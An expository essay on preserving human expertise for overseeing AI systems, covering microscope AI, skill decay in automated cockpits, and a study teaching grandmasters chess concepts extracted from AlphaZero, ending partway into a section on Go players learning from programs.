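# Preserving human understanding of a domain while AI systems operate in it

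## The proposal: learn from the system while it works

Human oversight of an AI system depends on people who know the field it works in. When the system takes over most of the work, those people get less practice, and fewer newcomers learn the field the way their teachers did. After some years, hardly anyone may be left who can tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. One proposed remedy is to keep the system running while people study what it has learned and teach that to human experts, so that the experts' understanding has some chance of keeping up.

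Battery research shows the kind of judgement at stake. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new solid-state electrolyte, a solid material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes, will conduct lithium ions very well, and a chemist has to decide whether to make it. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that an attempt at synthesis can take months, and they describe what a competent researcher considers first. She asks whether the high predicted conductivity results from the simulation's assumptions, such as its approximation of the forces between atoms, and whether it would hold in a real sample, which consists of many small grains with boundaries that resist the ions. She also considers which unwanted compounds may form when she fires the material in a furnace. Some of what she knows has never appeared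 in print, such as which published recipes reliably fail and which families of materials several laboratories have tried and quietly dropped.

She cannot make every predicted material to test it. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and Bisht and colleagues report that independent experimenters had made 736 of them by the time of publication. Someone has to choose which structures to make and be able to reject candidates.

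People's *oversight capacity* is how well they do this, measured by the share of a system's consequential errors that they detect in time to act on them. This share means little without a count of the good answers they reject, since a chemist who rejected every candidate would catch every error but never build a battery. Oversight capacity can shrink through *deskilling*, when people lose a skill because a machine now does the task, or *never-skilling*, when they fail to acquire the skill because a machine did the task during their training. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes never-skilling in science, with a generation that can operate the tools of research but lacks the grounding to question them. People who still have the skill may not use it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own knowledge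 or the evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Riley's review of how people use automation treats such biased decisions and failures of monitoring as results of overreliance.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, proposed learning from a model instead of letting it act. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, when Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah had noticed that people who worried about the dangers of AI agents, systems that take actions in the world, mostly assumed that someone had to build them anyway. In his alternative, people would train a model to predict a body of data, examine it with interpretability tools, and use what it had learned to decide what to do.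 He called this *microscope AI*.

Olah used Google Translate as a contrast. A person who pastes in a sentence gets a translation but learns little about either language, even though the network must have learned a great deal about both to translate it. A microscope would let people read that implicit knowledge, and its value would lie in what they learned rather than in the translations. In an earlier essay, Olah compared visualizing a network to looking through a telescope. The viewer learns something about the telescope, but he found what they learn about the stars more remarkable.

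The proposal assumes that people can read the network. Olah was more confident of that than many others in AI safety. He imagined something like decompiling a program, turning the network into code that people could understand, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel. He also conjectured that models become harder to read and then easier again as they grow more capable. Very simple models would be easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones would be hard to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Still stronger models would be clearer, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to stop around human level, as models began to use concepts that are crisp but alien.

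The shape of this curve is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the model. Experts can learn most from a model where it has learned things they don't know, and this is roughly where Olah expected it to become hard to interpret. Hubinger suspected that the decline would happen only if humans interpreted models unaided, and that an overseer with AI assistance might continue to understand models past that point. Neither of them had measurements for that part of the curve.

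A year later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced microscope AI to two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data you want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that it is not performing any optimization, meaning that it is not searching for actions or plans that serve some objective.
2. Use transparency tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

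The safety case depends on the check for optimization, since a model that only predicts should have no aims of its own. Hubinger was not sure that the check makes sense. A good enough model of the world can compute a given agent's best action, but probably only by running some kind of search. He left open whether modelling can be separated from optimization, even in theory.

His larger doubt was about competitiveness, which he split in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. He expected the training itself to be competitive, since predictive models such as GPT-2 had done well, but he did not know how much work it would take to extract what such models had learned. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. He saw this as "perhaps the biggest question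 mark", because microscope AI produces better-informed humans, who might not be able to match what agents would do without using agents themselves.

Hubinger thought the answer depended on the job. When an organization makes a few large decisions, keeping a human in the loop adds little burden, and it might be enough to improve that person's knowledge. His usual example was running a company, and he thought AI research might be another. Microscope AI would not directly help with fine motor control, or with small decisions too numerous to pay a person to make, although people might use the knowledge it provides to build other systems safely. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview that year, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he added the example of a factory where decisions come too fast for anyone to act on advice.

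Olah himself agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. By Hubinger's account, he was mostly counting on other uses of interpretability, especially auditing models for faults before release. He had some hope that the machine learning community might turn away from agents. Hubinger added that a coalition with a strong lead over its rivals might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time.

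### The weaker proposal

Neither of those things has become the normal way to do science with AI. Bisht and colleagues describe agents that search the literature, run code and, in a minority of cases, operate laboratory equipment, and they note that major funding bodies are investing in autonomous AI researchers. The version of Olah's idea that matters in practice is therefore weaker. The system keeps working, and people add *extraction*, which means turning what the model has learned into a form they can study, by inspecting its internals, examining its outputs or questioning it.

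Learning from a system while it works gives up the main safety benefit of microscope AI, in which the model never acts. People now need to understand the domain well enough to catch the system's bad decisions, rather than to make the decisions in its place. The competitiveness objection is much weaker, because the laboratory or hospital keeps the system's full performance and pays only for extracting and teaching what it knows. Some of the objection remains, because where decisions are too numerous and too low in value to justify paying a person to make them, paying a person to check them probably isn't justified either.

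As a way of preserving oversight, the weaker proposal rests on an argument in four steps.

1. Researchers can extract the system's knowledge. This fails if the knowledge does not fit into concepts people can hold, if getting it out costs too much, or if the extracted account is a plausible story that does not match what the model actually uses.
2. Experts can learn it. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters and concepts from the program AlphaZero. The step fails if only a handful of elite experts can follow the lesson, or if they master the examples and cannot apply the idea elsewhere.
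3. Experts keep the knowledge while the AI does the work. Deskilling would break this step within one career, a possibility that doctors have studied in colonoscopy. Never-skilling would break it between generations, since each new cohort has to learn the material without having done the work.
4. The knowledge lets experts catch the AI's errors. It will not if the errors lie outside what anyone extracted, if there is no time to apply it, or if automation bias leads people to wave the answer through.

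Losses compound across the steps. If each of the four steps succeeds for 80 per cent of the errors for which the previous step succeeded, people would catch about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the errors that nobody could spot without the extracted knowledge. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why success at an early step, such as a good lesson for grandmasters, is weak evidence on its own that oversight works.

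People would also have to keep learning from these systems, because developers replace them and a new version may have learned something its predecessor had not. Experts who understood the previous version would then need another round of extraction and teaching.

### Why skill decays

The reasons for expecting trouble at the third step long predate machine learning. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the jobs the designer cannot work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

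Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. He also needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant.

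Her account of knowledge bears more directly on extraction. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback on the results. She expected that operators who learned it as classroom theory, without practical exercises, would neither understand nor remember much of it. This is a serious problem for any plan to extract what a system knows and then teach it, because even an accurate lecture on the system's concepts is the sort of teaching she expected to fail. She also anticipated never-skilling, though she didn't use the term. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and the plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

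Monitoring was no easier, in her view. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

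The operator may also lack the competence to check the computer, which was installed because it does the job better. If it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Where human judgement was not good enough to begin with, Bainbridge wrote, the monitor has "an impossible task". Defenders of extraction can fairly reply that they want to close this gap by giving the monitor some of what the machine knows. Bainbridge instead suggested that if people must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is not the most efficient way to run the plant. The resulting loss of performance is Hubinger's competitiveness problem in another industry.

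Her paper is short and mostly argument. The part about decay can be tested in aviation, because airline pilots have supervised automation for decades and researchers can put them in a simulator and switch the automation off. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 hours of flight time. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (where the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away). They flew sometimes with the autopilot, sometimes by hand with the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make), and sometimes with neither, using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted a deviation when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude,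 or went clearly off course.

All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in basic hand-flying at the start of their careers, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, their hand-flying was mostly still sound. On arrival, they made 7 speed deviations in 48 assignments when hand-flying from basic instruments and 4 in 48 with the autopilot, and the differences between conditions in that phase were not statistically significant. The clearest problem came in missed approaches, where pilots seem to have done worse with partial automation than with none. They deviated from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and 2 of 32 without it.

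The pilots did worse at the mental side of flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steps through the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one could still tune a beacon, but in 5 of 32 cases pilots departed from their assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they had hand-flown the programmed route on arrival, those who strayed were off by an average of less than 1,000 feet. The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made the heading indicator, the altimeter and the airspeed indicators give false readings. The pilots had more frequent and more significant problems with these cognitive tasks (keeping track of position, working out the next step, recognizing a failed instrument) than with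 hand-flying. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like tying shoes or riding a bike, tend to stay with people who have learned them well, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, against 6.9 per cent when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while they used the automation. Casner and colleagues concluded that how well pilots retain their skills may depend on how actively they supervise. If that is right, supervision can be a form of practice, though a correlation among 16 volunteers is weak evidence for it.

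The study is also limited because it measured each pilot only once, so the decay is inferred from their earlier training, and because it had no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying without automation. Its results do agree with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner's team set out to extend. That study trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and found the same split between hand-eye and cognitive skills. Hand skills can decline too. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, put 57 Airbus pilots through a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that practice and training affected how well they flew by hand.

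The split is a problem for AI oversight. A chemist who doubts a predicted conductivity, or an engineer who checks a program for faults, relies almost entirely on recalling, tracking and noticing, the skills that declined first in pilots.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting the operator run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that suggestion was laughable, providing a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but learning fast reactions requires an accurate one. She admitted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

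Aviation regulators have come to a similar view. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats manual flying as one part of a pilot's work, alongside managing the automation and monitoring the flight. In *AC 120-123*, bLizZuE, a user of a pilots' forum, quoted a passage in which the agency encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, with varying combinations of the automatic systems switched off. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recommends that airlines identify suitable occasions for manual flying in regular service. These are recommendations, and the right amount of manual flying is unclear. In a safety alert on the subject, the FAA appears to accept quotas, such as ten hours a month, only where they rest on scientific evidence.

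Practising by hand also carries risks. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, wanted operators to formally assess the risks of doing it on real flights. In fields where the AI is clearly better than the person, any case done by hand for practice may be done worse, to the detriment of a patient or customer, unless the practice takes place on a simulator or on old cases.

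Practice is the main alternative to extraction. It maintains the skills people already have but can't teach them what only the machine has learned, so it helps less with oversight as the system surpasses them. Extraction might supply the missing knowledge, but if Bainbridge was right about use and feedback, people will lose it again unless they also practise with it. Both take time from the same experts, and which should get more of it depends on whether a well-practised human could catch the errors that matter.

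AI safety research has offered little on this so far. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 to see which risks they covered. Ten of the roughly 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, and none from any of the four years dealt with deskilling, though a keyword search will miss work that uses other words.

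People who write about AI in science have been more worried. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that plans for human scientists to direct AI ones depend on a continued supply of experts. It asks where those experts will come from, since they develop their intuitions through first-hand work on hard problems. Bisht and colleagues make the fullest case for preserving the expertise. They argue that science differs from a skill such as driving, which society may accept losing in exchange for safety and convenience. When an AI system proposes an unexpected result or a new theory, people without enough knowledge to evaluate it can only treat the system as an oracle. Bisht and colleagues therefore propose that research students run experiments and reproduce known results even where a model has already predicted the outcome correctly, just as schools kept teaching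 arithmetic after the calculator arrived.

They offer this as speculation about how science might change and have no trial showing that it works. But their argument also implies a problem for extraction that Hubinger did not raise. Much of what the battery chemist knows about failed recipes and misleading measurements was never published, so a model trained on the published record has not learned it, and no tool for reading the model will find it there. The chemist learned it at the bench, and if her students spend their time studying the model instead, that knowledge will be lost when she retires.

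## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a fairly direct test of the first two steps, extracting a system's knowledge and teaching it to experts. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, so a strong program probably contains ideas that grandmasters lack. Players have recorded their games and theories for centuries, which gives researchers a good estimate of what humans already know. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it could not inherit gaps in the human record the way a model trained on published research could.

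AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses the network repeatedly to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero chooses a move.

### Human ideas in a self-taught program

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether the network contained concepts that a chess player would recognize. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict one fact about a position from the network's *activations*, the numbers that one of its layers produces for that position. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer carries that information in an accessible form. The team tested 116 concepts they had programmed themselves, such as whether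 a player still has both bishops, plus the components of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They fitted most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on 30,000 others.

They found many of the concepts. The probes detected little before about 32,000 training steps, and then their accuracy rose quickly. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the weight for each type of piece had settled near its conventional value, such as about nine pawns for a queen.

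Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and the world champion from 2000 to 2007, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from four points in its training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth, while the later versions differed mainly in how well they judged king safety. The team also measured the network and found that it learned piece values before king safety. For concepts that people already have, the results of inspecting the network's internals matched what a very strong player saw in its games.

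A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues also learned much less from probing the second half of the network. In most cases, probe accuracy stopped rising, or fell, after about the tenth of 20 layers. When the team used an algorithm to break the activations down into recurring patterns without human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

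A different kind of chess program shows a steeper decline. In their 2025 paper *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They looked for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. Their best method detected most of these with 80 to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, not far above guessing. They conclude that the representations that win games are "alien" to human thinking. Their measurements don't establish this, because failing to find human concepts in a layer does not show what is there instead. A late layer may have discarded information that no longer affects the choice of move. Still, if a chess network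 holds the crisp but alien concepts that Olah expected of very capable models, its late layers are a sensible place to look for them.

McGrath's team also found that retraining AlphaZero could change which moves it preferred. They trained it four times from different random starting points and compared the networks in the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening. Two networks gave the Berlin defence, a knight move by Black, a probability of around 90 per cent, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly favoured a pawn move. Many players today consider the two moves equally good, so neither preference was a mistake. But lessons drawn from one version of a system may still describe its successor poorly.

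### Searching for what only the machine knows

A probe can only find an idea that somebody has already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas that a model represents and uses but no human expert yet has. They write M for what machines know and H for what humans know, so these ideas make up M−H, or *machine-only knowledge*. The overlap, M∩H, contains ideas such as the value of a queen.

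A program can surpass people by calculating more, by reasoning in new ways with familiar knowledge, or by having knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues were interested in the last two, which are hard to separate from calculation in practice. *Pattern Recognition and Selective Search*, a comparison of AlphaZero with human experts, points out that both rely mainly on recognizing patterns and exploring selected lines, but AlphaZero looks ahead more extensively. Some of its superiority may therefore come from calculation that could not be taught to a grandmaster.

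Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where knowledge must help with some task and a unit must contain nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer, and they write this direction as a vector v with one weight for each activation. For a position with activations z, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present.

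To find v without a human label, they used AlphaZero's own search. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it considers worse. If the program prefers the first line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along it than along an inferior line. With z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those at the same depth of the inferior one, the problem is:

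minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t.

The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimizing it pushes most weights to zero, so the solution uses only a small set of activations. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and at some depth they were (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) in the inferior one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would satisfy the inequality because it gives the lines scores of 3 and 1, whereas (0, 0, 1) would violate it with scores of 2 and 4. One of the layers the team searched has 16,384 numbers, and the same vector has to work at every depth. As written, a vector of all zeros would also satisfy every inequality, so a working version needs another condition, such as a minimum margin between the two scores.

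Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans, the team reversed the inequality, which required the concept to be weaker along the chosen line. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also added inferior lines that branched off one or more moves later, because each extra comparison rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

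To choose starting positions, the team took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. With a gap of that size, the stronger player should score about 61 per cent of the points. The team kept the positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move, because it expected these to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

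### From thousands of numbers to a few concepts

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and computed the *rank* of the resulting activations, the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, which produces the move probabilities, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human ones. The raw positions had ranks of 728 and 730, so AlphaZero's games were not simply more varied on the board. The team took the difference in the activations as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and they searched those two layers.

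The search produced many vectors. Some represented ideas that players already know, and others fitted only a single position. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. For each vector, the team collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the vector's inequalities. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy saved partway through training. The team chose the latest checkpoint whose top-ranked move matched the finished program's in less than 20 per cent of the prototypes, so that the student could play chess but did not yet have the concept. They then trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

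The team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any positions from a stronger player might help a weaker one. Students who studied prototypes improved considerably more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

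The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining concept's vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from the same number of directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer fit at every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

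The novelty filter is a limited test of whether a concept is new to people. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, and the human set reflects the positions that grandmasters reached in their games. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to play it, or avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human. The grandmasters' performance on the concepts before any teaching is better evidence that the concepts were new to people.

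### Two concepts on the board

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The retreat takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to organize a defence, but AlphaZero evaluates this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

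In a second, clearer example, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle put it on e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black can drive it away by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

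That pawn decides the game a few moves later. Black castles, and after an exchange in the centre White's queen stands on d4. Black then moves a knight, which allows a bishop to capture the queen. White takes the knight anyway, loses the queen, and takes the bishop in return. By the usual count White has given up nine points for six and should be in trouble. White then continues developing pieces rather than attacking immediately. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

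Players have long known that provoking a weakness can help and that a queen can be worth sacrificing, but the combination seemed new. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, and in one continuation it later gives up the pawn on b4, close to its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first and called the plan with the b-pawn "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. When they compared the concept's vector with those for named concepts, they found links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. Those links help describe the concept but aren't enough to teach anyone to play it.

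### The grandmasters' results

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed from person to person. In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third and final phase, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase.

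The researchers did not tell the grandmasters what a concept was called or which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach a theme through puzzles, and using this method meant the researchers did not have to put AlphaZero's ideas into words. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the grandmasters worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. This left them about four or five minutes to study each solution. The researchers marked a correct move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong, which made it harder to score by luck but meant the marking required some judgement.

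| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters did better after the lesson. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before it and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. (The paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which fits a total of 16 puzzles rather than 15, but one puzzle makes little difference to the result.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The first grandmaster, whose score started at zero and so could not fall, contributed five of the 11 extra solutions. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

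At baseline, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's idea in only a quarter of the puzzles, even with time to think. They described the ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one found a solution hard to spot even after seeing it.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The study had no control group, so its results don't show whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or something more general about these puzzles. By the third phase they had seen a dozen or more examples in which the obvious move was wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this may have primed them to look for strange moves, but reply that elite players search for hidden ideas anyway and are harder to prime than most. This is plausible, but it does not rule out priming, especially since the same players had missed three-quarters of the ideas only a few hours of work earlier.

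In the test on AlphaZero's own checkpoints, the researchers gave some students random positions from AlphaZero's games to see how much any good material would help. They could have given some grandmasters random positions too, with AlphaZero's solutions. Without such a group, it is also unclear what the concept vectors contributed. The grandmasters saw only positions and strong continuations, which any modern engine can supply, and the vectors determined only which positions they studied together. If random positions had worked equally well, players could learn just as much from a program's moves alone, as Go players have tried to do for ten years.

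The statistics are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much an average would vary between repeated studies) of 0.12. The average matches the table's 11 extra solutions over 13 concepts, but the standard error is harder to reproduce. Scores change by whole puzzles, and the least varied way to get eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total gain of 11 is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.32 for those changes, and more for any other combination. The main text does not explain how the team calculated 0.12, so a different method may account for the gap.

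With the larger standard error, the average gain would be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone would still be an unlikely explanation. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. There were eight rises and two falls, and ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11 per cent of the time. Neither calculation accounts for each player contributing several concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

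Nobody seems to have run that larger study yet. Schut and colleagues say they cannot share AlphaZero's code or the games behind their study because both are proprietary. Other researchers could use Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design and maintained by volunteers. Lomasov and colleagues adapted the vector method to their transformer, but they used it to detect concepts that players already know and did not teach anyone. When they tested vectors fitted to ordinary chess on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so removes memorized openings, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. A vector that partly tracks familiar arrangements of pieces could mislead a student about where an idea applies.

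Even if the result holds, it applies to a small group of experts. The team chose world-class players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn machine-only knowledge from examples, and they expect others might need different teaching. Most fields cannot rely on a handful of top experts to check AI systems. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts can also pass on little except the puzzles, since neither he nor the researchers can fully explain it.

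*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up human learning. Schut and colleagues proposed letting students try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. Students can check those replies on the board, whereas a fluent explanation may not match what the program computed.

The method's coverage is also narrow. It finds only concepts that can be represented as a sparse vector in one layer, and it looks for a single concept behind each plan when there may be several. The 13 concepts in the human study are an unknown fraction of those AlphaZero has and people lack, and mastering them would not help an overseer with a mistake that involved a different concept.

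The main text reports no later test, so nobody knows whether the grandmasters retained the concepts a month later. The players worked on each problem before they saw the answer, which was an advantage over the classroom theory that Bainbridge distrusted. But she expected knowledge to last when people keep using it, and grandmasters may seldom use ideas that rarely arise in human games.

### Agreeing with AlphaZero and catching its mistakes

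This study differs most from oversight in how it defined success. A grandmaster scored a point by finding AlphaZero's move, so someone who had learned to copy the program perfectly would have scored full marks while also copying its every mistake. The teachability filter also rewards a student network for choosing the same move as its teacher. No puzzle required the grandmaster to notice that AlphaZero was wrong.

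The scores may also indicate how often the grandmasters would make the opposite error, rejecting a good answer. If they had been checking AlphaZero's play and had objected whenever its move differed from their own choice, they would have objected to 39 of 52 moves before the lesson and 27 of 51 afterwards. These figures probably overstate the false alarms, because a player might accept a move on seeing it that they would never have found alone. If the moves were good, the drop is a real improvement, although a supervisor who rejects half of a system's best ideas still wastes much of its value. But a player who had merely learned to trust AlphaZero's strange moves would show the same improvement, and automation bias begins with that kind of trust.

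Understanding a concept may still help players catch a program's errors. A player who understands the queen sacrifice knows it works because the black pawn stands on h6. If a program recommended the same sacrifice with the pawn still on h7, that player should see that White is losing, while someone who had learned only that AlphaZero often sacrifices its queen would accept the move.

Researchers could test this with material they already have. They could show grandmasters pairs of positions that differ only in the detail the idea depends on, and ask whether the plan works in each. Earlier versions of AlphaZero would supply mistakes that are more natural. The team has already collected positions where a weaker and a stronger version choose different moves, and the weaker version's move is presumably bad in many of them. The grandmasters would have to identify the bad moves without knowing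 how many there were. If they caught more bad moves after the lesson without rejecting more good ones, the extracted concepts would have improved their oversight.

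## Go: ten years of learning from stronger programs

Professional Go players have spent ten years with programs stronger than they are, compared with the few hours the grandmasters in the chess study spent with AlphaZero's ideas, and their game records show what they gained. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other, and a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game, which Schut and colleagues use as an example of machine-only knowledge, surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

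A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Comparable programs became publicly available in 2017, and serious players now review their games with them. The software shows the moves it prefers, the likely continuations and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. It gives no reasons, so players have to work those out themselves.

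### Better moves and earlier novelty

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the effect on professional play. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they had KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. Their *Decision Quality Index* is 100 per cent minus the difference between the two estimates. If KataGo estimates a 55 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 52 per cent after the professional's, the professional scores 97.

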